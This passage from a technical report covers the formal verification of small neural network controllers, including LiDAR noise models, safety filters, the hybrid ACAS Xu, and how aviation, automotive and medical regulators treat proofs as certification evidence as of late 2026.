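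The difficulty of a proof may indicate how likely a network is to crash. Both verified DDPG networks needed the smaller pieces, which suggests that they react strongly to small changes, and they crashed in 18 of 20 uncovered runs. This is weak evidence because each network had only ten runs.

### Putting measured errors into the model

Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) used these recordings again in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*. They trained a second network to predict which rays would go missing in each position, and set those rays to the maximum range. Four of the old controllers had been safe in 80%, 90%, 90% and 0% of the uncovered runs. In simulation with the noise model later used for the proof, the same four were safe in 88%, 92%, 98% and 29% of runs.

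This model is much closer to reality than the original formula, but it is too optimistic for all four controllers, especially the worst. The researchers also trained it on all 115 recordings, which left none for an independent test. They then added a "denoiser", a network that reconstructs the missing distances, and proved that one controller takes the turn safely under the modelled noise. The proof had 8,236 pieces, which took an average of three hours each, or about 2.8 years of computing time in total. The researchers did not drive the car again and left physical experiments for future work.

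The model of the machine's dynamics can also be wrong. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, which is not a formal verification study, compares a simulator with a real car during a J-turn, a fast reversal of direction.

The 2026 paper reports that the simulator's errors in sideways acceleration and body roll contradicted each other, since more sideways acceleration makes a real car roll more. The researchers found the defect only when they compared the two sets of data.

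Engineers can add a limit on such errors to F. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024) calculates a limit that depends on the state and the command. With a constant limit that lets the hospital cart move up to 10 centimetres further every second than the model predicts, the analysis has to assume that even a stationary cart creeps into the wall. If the cart may instead travel up to 10% further than its speed implies, a stationary cart stays where it is. The shortest possible next distance is then 0.45·d + 1.1, which is never below 2 metres when d is at least 2. However, the paper measures the gap between its equations and a detailed simulator, so the limit applies to a real machine only if that simulator is accurate.

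### Proofs without a time limit

A proof that covers only seven seconds does not show that the cart is safe afterwards. For the cart, it is easy to prove safety for all time. When the cart is d metres from the wall, any speed up to d − 2 metres per second leaves at least 2 metres after one second. The network stays within this limit because 0.5·d − 1 ≤ d − 2 whenever d is at least 2. A cart that starts at least 2 metres from the wall therefore always stays at least 2 metres away.

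This is a property of the network alone, but its limit comes from the machine's dynamics. With a reading every three seconds, the limit would be (d − 2)/3, and the network would violate it. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer apply this approach to more complicated machines in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. A logical proof establishes which commands are safe in each state, and a verifier then checks that the network outputs only those commands.

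*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies a related analysis to two networks that had driven flawlessly in simulation, and finds many counterexamples. The paper attributes the discrepancy to the simulator, for instance its choice of starting situations, but acknowledges that in other cases the mathematical model could be wrong. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, 2025) adds bounded disturbances to the proof. The bound on disturbances also limits how much rounding error the control loop can tolerate, so a tool can use it to choose fixed-point number formats that preserve the guarantee.

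### Protection while the machine runs

If engineers cannot prove the network is safe, they can limit what it can do. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor hands control to a simpler, trusted controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could no longer keep it safe. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) combine this design with a functional monitor for autonomous systems such as robots and vehicles.

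A safety filter works on individual commands. Suppose the cart needs v²/4 metres to brake from speed v. The filter accepts a request to speed up only if the cart can drive at the new speed for a second and still stop in time:

v + v²/4 ≤ d.

When the cart is 3 metres from the wall, the filter limits its speed to 2 metres per second. If a flipped bit makes the network output 4 metres per second, the filter reduces it to 2. The cart then travels at most 2 metres before the next decision and needs 1 more metre to stop. In the worst case it stops exactly at the wall, so a real filter would add a margin.

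With a safety filter, the proof covers the filter, the brakes and the machine's dynamics rather than the network, so the network can be any size. A filter on a separate processor still works even if someone replaces the network's weights. However, the machine needs a safe fallback action, which is easier to provide for a cart than for an aircraft because an aircraft cannot stop in the air.

### The hybrid ACAS Xu

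*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* uses the original ACAS Xu table as the fallback. According to Pagetti (2023), replacing the table with neural networks reduces the memory from 4 gigabytes to 3 megabytes. The hybrid design keeps the networks and adds only the parts of the table that cover cases where the networks have no proof.

The hybrid ACAS Xu paper divides the possible encounters into boxes whose corners are entries in the table. For each box, a verifier checks that the network gives only advice that the table also gives there. A fast, incomplete tool handles the easy boxes, and slower, complete tools handle the rest. In flight, a small program looks up the current box, and if the proof for that box failed, the aircraft follows the table.

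The researchers fixed both aircraft's speeds and assumed equal altitudes, which left 304,000 boxes. Each failed box takes 24 bytes to store, and all the failed boxes for the researchers' own networks fitted into about 4 kilobytes. The slower tools took 48 to 63 hours for each network design. Allowing the speeds to vary gives about 36.8 billion boxes, which would take more than 600 years at the same rate. The researchers argue that their fixed speeds are the worst case most of the time, but the proof does not cover the exceptions.

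The guarantee is also relative to the table, so if the table gives bad advice in some encounter, the hybrid system can give it too. In about 13% of the boxes, the table gives more than one piece of advice, and the network may switch between them at a different point than the table does.

### When the fallback uses the same sensors

| Protection | What it guards against | What it needs from the sensors |
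|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Any behaviour of the network | The machine's state, early enough to switch |
| Safety filter | Any unsafe command | The state at every decision, with a limit on its error |
| Hybrid ACAS Xu | Differences between network and table | Distance, angles and speeds accurate enough to find the right box |

Critics object that a fallback helps little if it reads the same sensors as the network. Engineers can compensate for small sensor errors with a margin. If the distance reading may be up to half a metre too long, the filter can subtract half a metre before computing the speed limit. At a reading of 3 metres, this lowers the limit from 2 to about 1.7 metres per second.

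However, the filter does not protect against a missing LiDAR ray. If the sensor reports its maximum of 5 metres when the wall is 3 metres away, the filter allows a speed of 2.9 metres per second. After a second at that speed, the cart is 10 centimetres from the wall and needs about 2 metres to stop. The hybrid ACAS Xu has the same weakness, because a wrong position makes both the network and the table give the wrong advice.

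The objection therefore holds for sensor faults, though the fallback still protects against errors in the network. A fallback often needs much less information than the network, so it can have a simple sensor of its own. The cart's emergency brake could use an ultrasonic sensor, which does not depend on how a surface reflects light. In the incubator, a thermostat that reads the slipped skin probe would keep the heater on, just as the network does. A cut-out with its own air sensor cannot detect that the baby is too hot, but can switch off the heater before the air under the hood passes a set limit.

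## What certification accepts as evidence

Manufacturers need regulatory approval before a neural network can be used in an airliner or a hospital incubator. Regulators rely heavily on records that show how engineers got from the requirements to the finished software. Ordinary programming produces these records, but training a network does not. Aviation regulators have done much of the work on possible substitutes for these records, including a trial of formal proofs.

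### Requirements and lines of code

DO-178C, the standard for software in civil aircraft, bases the amount of evidence it requires on the worst effect a failure could have. Design assurance level (DAL) A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous failures, C for major ones and D for minor ones. ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, also uses the letters A to D, but D is its strictest level.

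Both standards expect engineers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to a requirement. A conventional incubator controller might contain this line:

`if (skin >= 38.0) power = fmin(power, 10.0);`

An auditor can trace a line of code to the requirement that heater power stay at or below 10% when the baby is warm. If no test executes that line, the coverage report shows it as untested. Either a test is missing or the program does something no requirement calls for.

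A trained weight has no such history. In the two-input network from the earlier sections, the stored weight 109 affects the output for almost every input and implements no particular requirement. In his talk *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023), an engineer at the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, therefore calls the traceability objectives irrelevant for neural networks. The FAA, the American aviation authority, also writes in a research plan that such tracing is infeasible for many AI technologies.

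Coverage is no more useful. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test can be enough for 100% coverage. In the integer version of the two-input network, a test with both inputs at 0 achieves full coverage because it runs every multiplication. The network gives a correct answer, but the test misses the counterexample at q₁ = 4 and q₂ = 0.

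Most of the existing certification process still works for a neural network. Engineers can trace and test the code that multiplies and adds, and they can write requirements for the system around it. But they can't show in the usual way that training has not introduced behaviour nobody asked for.

A proof over all inputs could fill that gap. In aviation, DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, already allows formal methods as evidence about ordinary software. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) suggests that proofs about a network might justify relaxing some of the requirements on its training.

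### ForMuLA

In April 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace published the results of ForMuLA ("Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance"), a joint project on this idea. Learning assurance is EASA's term for the evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the training process and that the network performs well enough on new and disturbed inputs.

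The project's example was a deep network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground. The team used statistical methods to check data quality and formal methods to check stability, robustness and monotonicity properties.

Cofer uses "stability" and "robustness" differently from verification researchers. Stability, which they call local robustness, concerns small disturbances around the training points. Robustness, in his definition, concerns inputs near the edge of the operational design domain. His third concern, generalisation, covers inputs inside that domain but between the training points.

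A requirement such as "a small sensor error never changes the estimate much" applies to every possible input. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) describe how Collins handled requirements of this kind in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*:

1. They wrote the requirement as a mathematical property.
2. They replaced that property with many local ones, each about a small region around one point in the test data.
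3. They translated the local properties into linear constraints for an existing verifier.
4. They combined abstract interpretation, which computes sound bounds like those in the second section, with simulations that search for counterexamples.

The second step makes the problem manageable but weakens the result. Even if a verifier proves the property around every test point, the property remains unproven for inputs outside those regions. Kirov and colleagues leave a mathematical bound on this gap for later work.

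Collins also contributed networks from this application to the yearly verification competition. The winning tool in 2025 settled every problem but found counterexamples to 23 of the 62 properties (see the second section). Some of these properties allowed very large changes in the inputs. For each counterexample, a manufacturer would have to retrain the network, narrow the requirement, or argue that the violation is harmless.

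In 2023, EASA named the tools' limited scalability as the main challenge. Scalability is now less of a challenge for networks of this size, as six of the seven tools in the 2025 competition settled all 62 problems. EASA had launched another research project, MLEAP, in May 2022 to find concrete ways to meet the learning assurance objectives, and it planned to use ForMuLA's results in one part of it.

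The table lists EASA's main technical objectives, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe them, and what a proof can contribute to each. ForMuLA applied formal methods to the first two. The assessments in the other rows follow from the limits described in earlier sections.

| What EASA asks for | What a proof about the network contributes |
|---|---|
| Outputs stay stable when inputs change slightly | Proofs around test points, or over whole ranges if there are few inputs |
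| The network behaves as intended | A proof of each requirement that engineers can write as a condition on inputs and outputs |
| The data are complete, correct and representative | Nothing |
| A numerical limit on errors with new data | Little, because the right answer for a new input is usually unknown |
| The network loses nothing when it moves to the device | A guarantee only if the proof covers the deployed network |
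| People can understand how the outputs arise | Very little |

The bearing estimator was a cautious choice. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) explains that operators may rely on such monitoring only for maintenance tasks that do not affect safety. ForMuLA showed that engineers can produce this evidence for an industrial network, but it therefore did not test whether an authority would accept it for a network that could cause an accident.

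### Aviation rules in late 2026

The rules for aircraft are still drafts. The table shows the position in October 2026.

| Document | Status | Content |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposed on 10 November 2025; comments closed in March 2026 | General requirements for AI that assists people or works with them |
| EASA's second proposal | Planned for 2026 | Applies the general requirements to each branch of aviation |
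| EASA's concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published on 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 | A development process for networks trained before use |

NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response to the EU's AI Act, which applies to aviation through existing aviation law. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) reports that the proposal covers data-driven AI, including supervised and unsupervised learning. EASA told Halldale, in *Navigating the Runway*, that it would limit the criticality of AI systems at first and would not allow them to keep learning in operation. As of September 2026, EASA had not yet answered the comments on the proposal, according to AVweb.

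That second limit does not affect the maker of a small embedded network, because its weights are fixed anyway. The first matters more. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially refuse applications in which the learned part has level A or B. The June concept paper, by contrast, explores systems whose human user may be remote or absent. EASA is studying such systems, but the paper does not mean that it will approve them soon.

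ED-324 would give manufacturers a process for developing and checking a learned component. In 2019, EUROCAE, a European standards body, and its American counterpart, SAE International, formed a joint committee for this work. The first SAE ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments, according to the two bodies' *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). They were then aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE still listed the document as a draft in late October 2026.

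The first edition will cover only networks trained offline on labelled examples, up to level C. It leaves the existing software and hardware standards in place and adds a stage between them and the system requirements, in which engineers manage the data, train the network and verify it. They then have to show that the trained network still performs as well after they implement it. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that checking the software and hardware separately cannot establish this, so engineers have to test the integrated system. A change of chip or development environment also requires a new analysis.

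The FAA works case by case and has doubts about the draft, because it concentrates on the development process and says less about how to evaluate the finished network. In meetings with manufacturers, the FAA has described six characteristics that it wants them to measure:

- precision, or how closely the output matches the expected output in the data;
- behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain;
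- expected error on new inputs;
- statistical confidence in the output;
- sensitivity to changes in the input;
- completeness of the data.

Formal methods are best suited to assessing sensitivity. For example, the Lipschitz constant in Murray's work is an upper limit on sensitivity. A verifier can also check behaviour inside the domain if engineers can state what behaviour is acceptable. The other four depend mostly on data.

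The FAA's research programme has not settled what certification should accept as evidence either. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) recommends new standards and certification processes for AI. It also assesses run-time assurance, in which a monitor and a fallback protect the aircraft from a faulty network. The report appeared in June 2026, but the project behind it ended in September 2024.

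### How formal methods fit into the rules

In aviation, manufacturers may choose to propose a formal proof about a network as evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal methods among the techniques EASA is exploring as acceptable ways to meet its objectives. The regulators have not yet issued guidelines on which tools and methods to use, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). When EASA summarised its approach for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, it asked for verification, robustness testing and monitoring in use, but did not mention formal methods.

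A manufacturer that submits a proof as evidence must also justify the method and tool used to produce it. DO-333 requires an argument that the method is sound. If the tool replaces a check that engineers would otherwise have to do, and nobody verifies its output, aviation rules require the manufacturer to qualify the tool by providing evidence that it works correctly for that purpose.

This is a serious obstacle for today's neural network verifiers, which are large research programs under rapid development. In the 2025 competition, some of the leading ones reported false properties as proved. Proof certificates, described in the fourth section, offer a way around this. If a small program checks every step of a proof, the manufacturer can qualify that program instead of the verifier. Changing the verifier would then not require a new qualification.

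### A network that recommends a cruising altitude

The best-documented aviation approval so far is for a small Collins Aerospace network that replaces an algorithm needing much more computation. The network is used in the Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot. Because the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, the function is rated level D, the lowest level at which a failure still has some effect on safety.

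Kyle Ford of Collins said on a panel that the company had chosen a modest function to test the certification path itself, and had worked on it with the FAA for over a year (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). Collins described the network, its operating conditions, the data and the training procedure, and supplied test results on accuracy and reliability. The FAA then approved an issue paper, which records how the company may show that the function meets the regulations. The paper applies to several types of equipment.

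Bezzecchi and colleagues list no formal proof among the evidence for this case, and Level D did not require one. Cofer explains that authorities treat software at this level as a black box, so the maker has to show through tests that it meets its requirements but does not have to rule out unintended functions. The case therefore shows that a network can get through the existing process, but not how the FAA would judge a proof.

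Approving an issue paper does not approve the product, and Bezzecchi and colleagues do not say whether equipment containing the network has received final approval. They expected the first European approvals by the end of 2025. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois names two candidates: a system that warns pilots when the aircraft may run off the end of the runway, and one that detects other aircraft. It is unclear whether EASA has approved either.

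Medical regulators have approved neural networks for years, on different evidence. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic eye disease. The main evidence was a trial with 900 patients. IDx-DR is much larger than the networks on microcontrollers, but it is safety-related because a wrong answer can delay treatment. No publicly documented approval of a safety-related product, in aviation or elsewhere, appears to rest on a formal proof about its neural network.

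### Cars, machines and medical devices

Other industries also have new rules, or new guidance on applying old ones. None of the documents in the table requires a formal proof.

| Field | Document | What it asks of a small fixed network |
|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), together with ISO 26262 | A safety argument that connects requirements, data, design, tests and monitoring in use |
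| Functional safety in general | ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | Nothing binding; it helps engineers decide how far existing standards apply |
| Machinery in the EU | Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, from 20 January 2027 | An independent assessment, if the network performs a safety function and its behaviour counts as "self-evolving" |
| Medical devices in the EU | Regulation (EU) 2017/745 | Risk management, a documented software process and clinical evidence |

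ISO 26262 lists formal verification among its methods for checking software units and recommends it at the two strictest levels. A car maker could therefore include a proof about a network in the safety argument that ISO/PAS 8800 requires. The proof would support one part of that argument, and other parts would have to show that the training data represent the roads where the car will drive and that the proven property is the right one.

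TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing functional safety standards are sufficient for the first. For the second, engineers can identify additional properties and methods that close the gap left by those standards. For the third, no known methods close it. There is a good case for placing a network with four inputs and a proof over its whole operating range in the second class, and a weaker case for a camera network. ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, TS 22440, that would contain actual requirements.

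The machinery regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It is unclear whether this covers a network whose weights are fixed before sale, since its behaviour comes from machine learning but does not evolve in the machine. A manufacturer should ask the assessor early how they interpret the phrase.

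Updates are a more pressing issue for medical devices. When the incubator's maker retrains its network for smaller babies, the new version may need a new assessment. The US FDA lets makers describe such changes in advance, along with the tests each new version must pass. A formal specification would fit well into such a plan. The maker could commit to re-proving the 10% heater limit for every release, which takes a verifier little time on a network with four inputs.

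The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products already covered by their own EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Act requires an appropriate level of robustness but leaves the method to the maker and future standards.

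### Duties that concern attackers

Aviation's new standard leaves out much of what the earlier sections on hardware security cover. In February 2024 the Aerospace Industries Association complained, in *Securing Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, that the standards committees were working only on accidental errors and ignoring attacks on AI. It said the first edition had to include cybersecurity. The August 2025 draft nevertheless excludes information security. The committee has set up a separate group to address it, and EUROCAE plans to publish that group's report by the end of 2026.

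Aircraft makers still have to meet the general security rules for aircraft, but those rules do not specify how to show that the weights in the device are the ones the proof covers. A manufacturer could follow ED-324 and yet store the weights in memory that a maintenance laptop can overwrite.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to most other products with software. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. From 11 December 2027, they must also design their products securely, protect programs and data against unauthorised changes, and supply security updates. Medical devices, cars and certified aviation equipment are exempt because they have their own rules. The Act therefore doesn't cover the incubator, but it does cover a factory's vibration monitor with the same chip and a similar network. Secure elements are on the Act's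 list of critical products, which can face the strictest form of assessment.

ETSI EN 304 223 is a European standard specifically for AI systems, published by the telecommunications body ETSI. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from secure design to secure end of life, and address threats such as poisoned training data, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*. The signed manifest and security counter from the section on hardware roots of trust would be reasonable ways to protect a network during deployment and maintenance, but they would not help against poisoned data, because the maker would sign the poisoned network too.

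### How much a proof should count

Cofer makes the strongest case for proofs as a route to approval. He proposes starting with networks that have a few well-defined numerical inputs, each with a known minimum and maximum. He argues that manufacturers could justify the absence of unintended behaviour in such networks, even at level A, by combining a full learning assurance process with formal methods, ordinary mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. He excludes networks that process images, which cannot yet meet these objectives.

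His talk also describes how Collins engineers and a colleague used the verifier Marabou to examine a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. When both aircraft flew in the same direction and were less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned away, as it should. But it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. A coverage report could not have shown this, and a test could have shown it only if someone had chosen a suitable encounter.

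Critics reply that proofs cover the easiest part of the safety case. The 2021 white paper points out that methods such as Reluplex can handle only properties that engineers can write as linear expressions, which are a fraction of what a system has to do. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) objects that, for networks like those for ACAS Xu, formal methods have proved selected properties but not complete agreement with the intended behaviour over the whole input space. The hybrid ACAS Xu in the previous section came close to that, but only for fixed speeds.

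Another argument is that proofs work best for functions that engineers could have implemented without a network. Cofer himself says that machine learning is unnecessary for the simplest functions, because conventional alternatives exist and the network only saves memory or computing time. Networks are most useful for perception, which is also the hardest function to verify.

That objection is weaker for small devices, because an on-board computer can often run a function only if it uses less memory, as with ACAS Xu. A proof for such a network removes a real obstacle to using it.

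The objection about data is harder to answer. Durand, an engineer at the air taxi company Joby Aviation, told the panel that developers must show that their training data represent the weather, lighting and geometry the aircraft will meet. Evans quotes him as calling this hard but manageable. Proofs about a camera network do not help developers show this, and doing so may be most of the work of certifying a device with a camera.

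The weight a proof deserves therefore depends on what it covers. Proofs around test points, like those for the bearing estimator, are better evidence than single tests, but the points are still only a sample of the operating range. A proof over the whole range provides the evidence about unintended behaviour that traceability and coverage used to provide, at least for the properties in the specification.

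For the smallest networks, a manufacturer can get the same result by exhaustive testing, which every authority already understands. A network that takes four 8-bit readings has about 4.3 billion possible inputs. A server that imitates the chip's integer arithmetic and runs a million inputs a second can test them all in 72 minutes. An assessor who distrusts verification software can read the test program, which needs little more than four nested loops, and repeat the run.

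So far, EASA's initial policy and the first edition of ED-324 go no higher than level C, whatever proof the manufacturer supplies. Cofer's proposal would allow a simple, fully verified network at level A. ADIMA, the system from the first section that identifies cabin lights by their electrical behaviour, would be a natural candidate for that proposal because it has only a few numerical inputs. Its developers rate a wrong identification as potentially catastrophic, which puts it at level A, above the limit in both documents.
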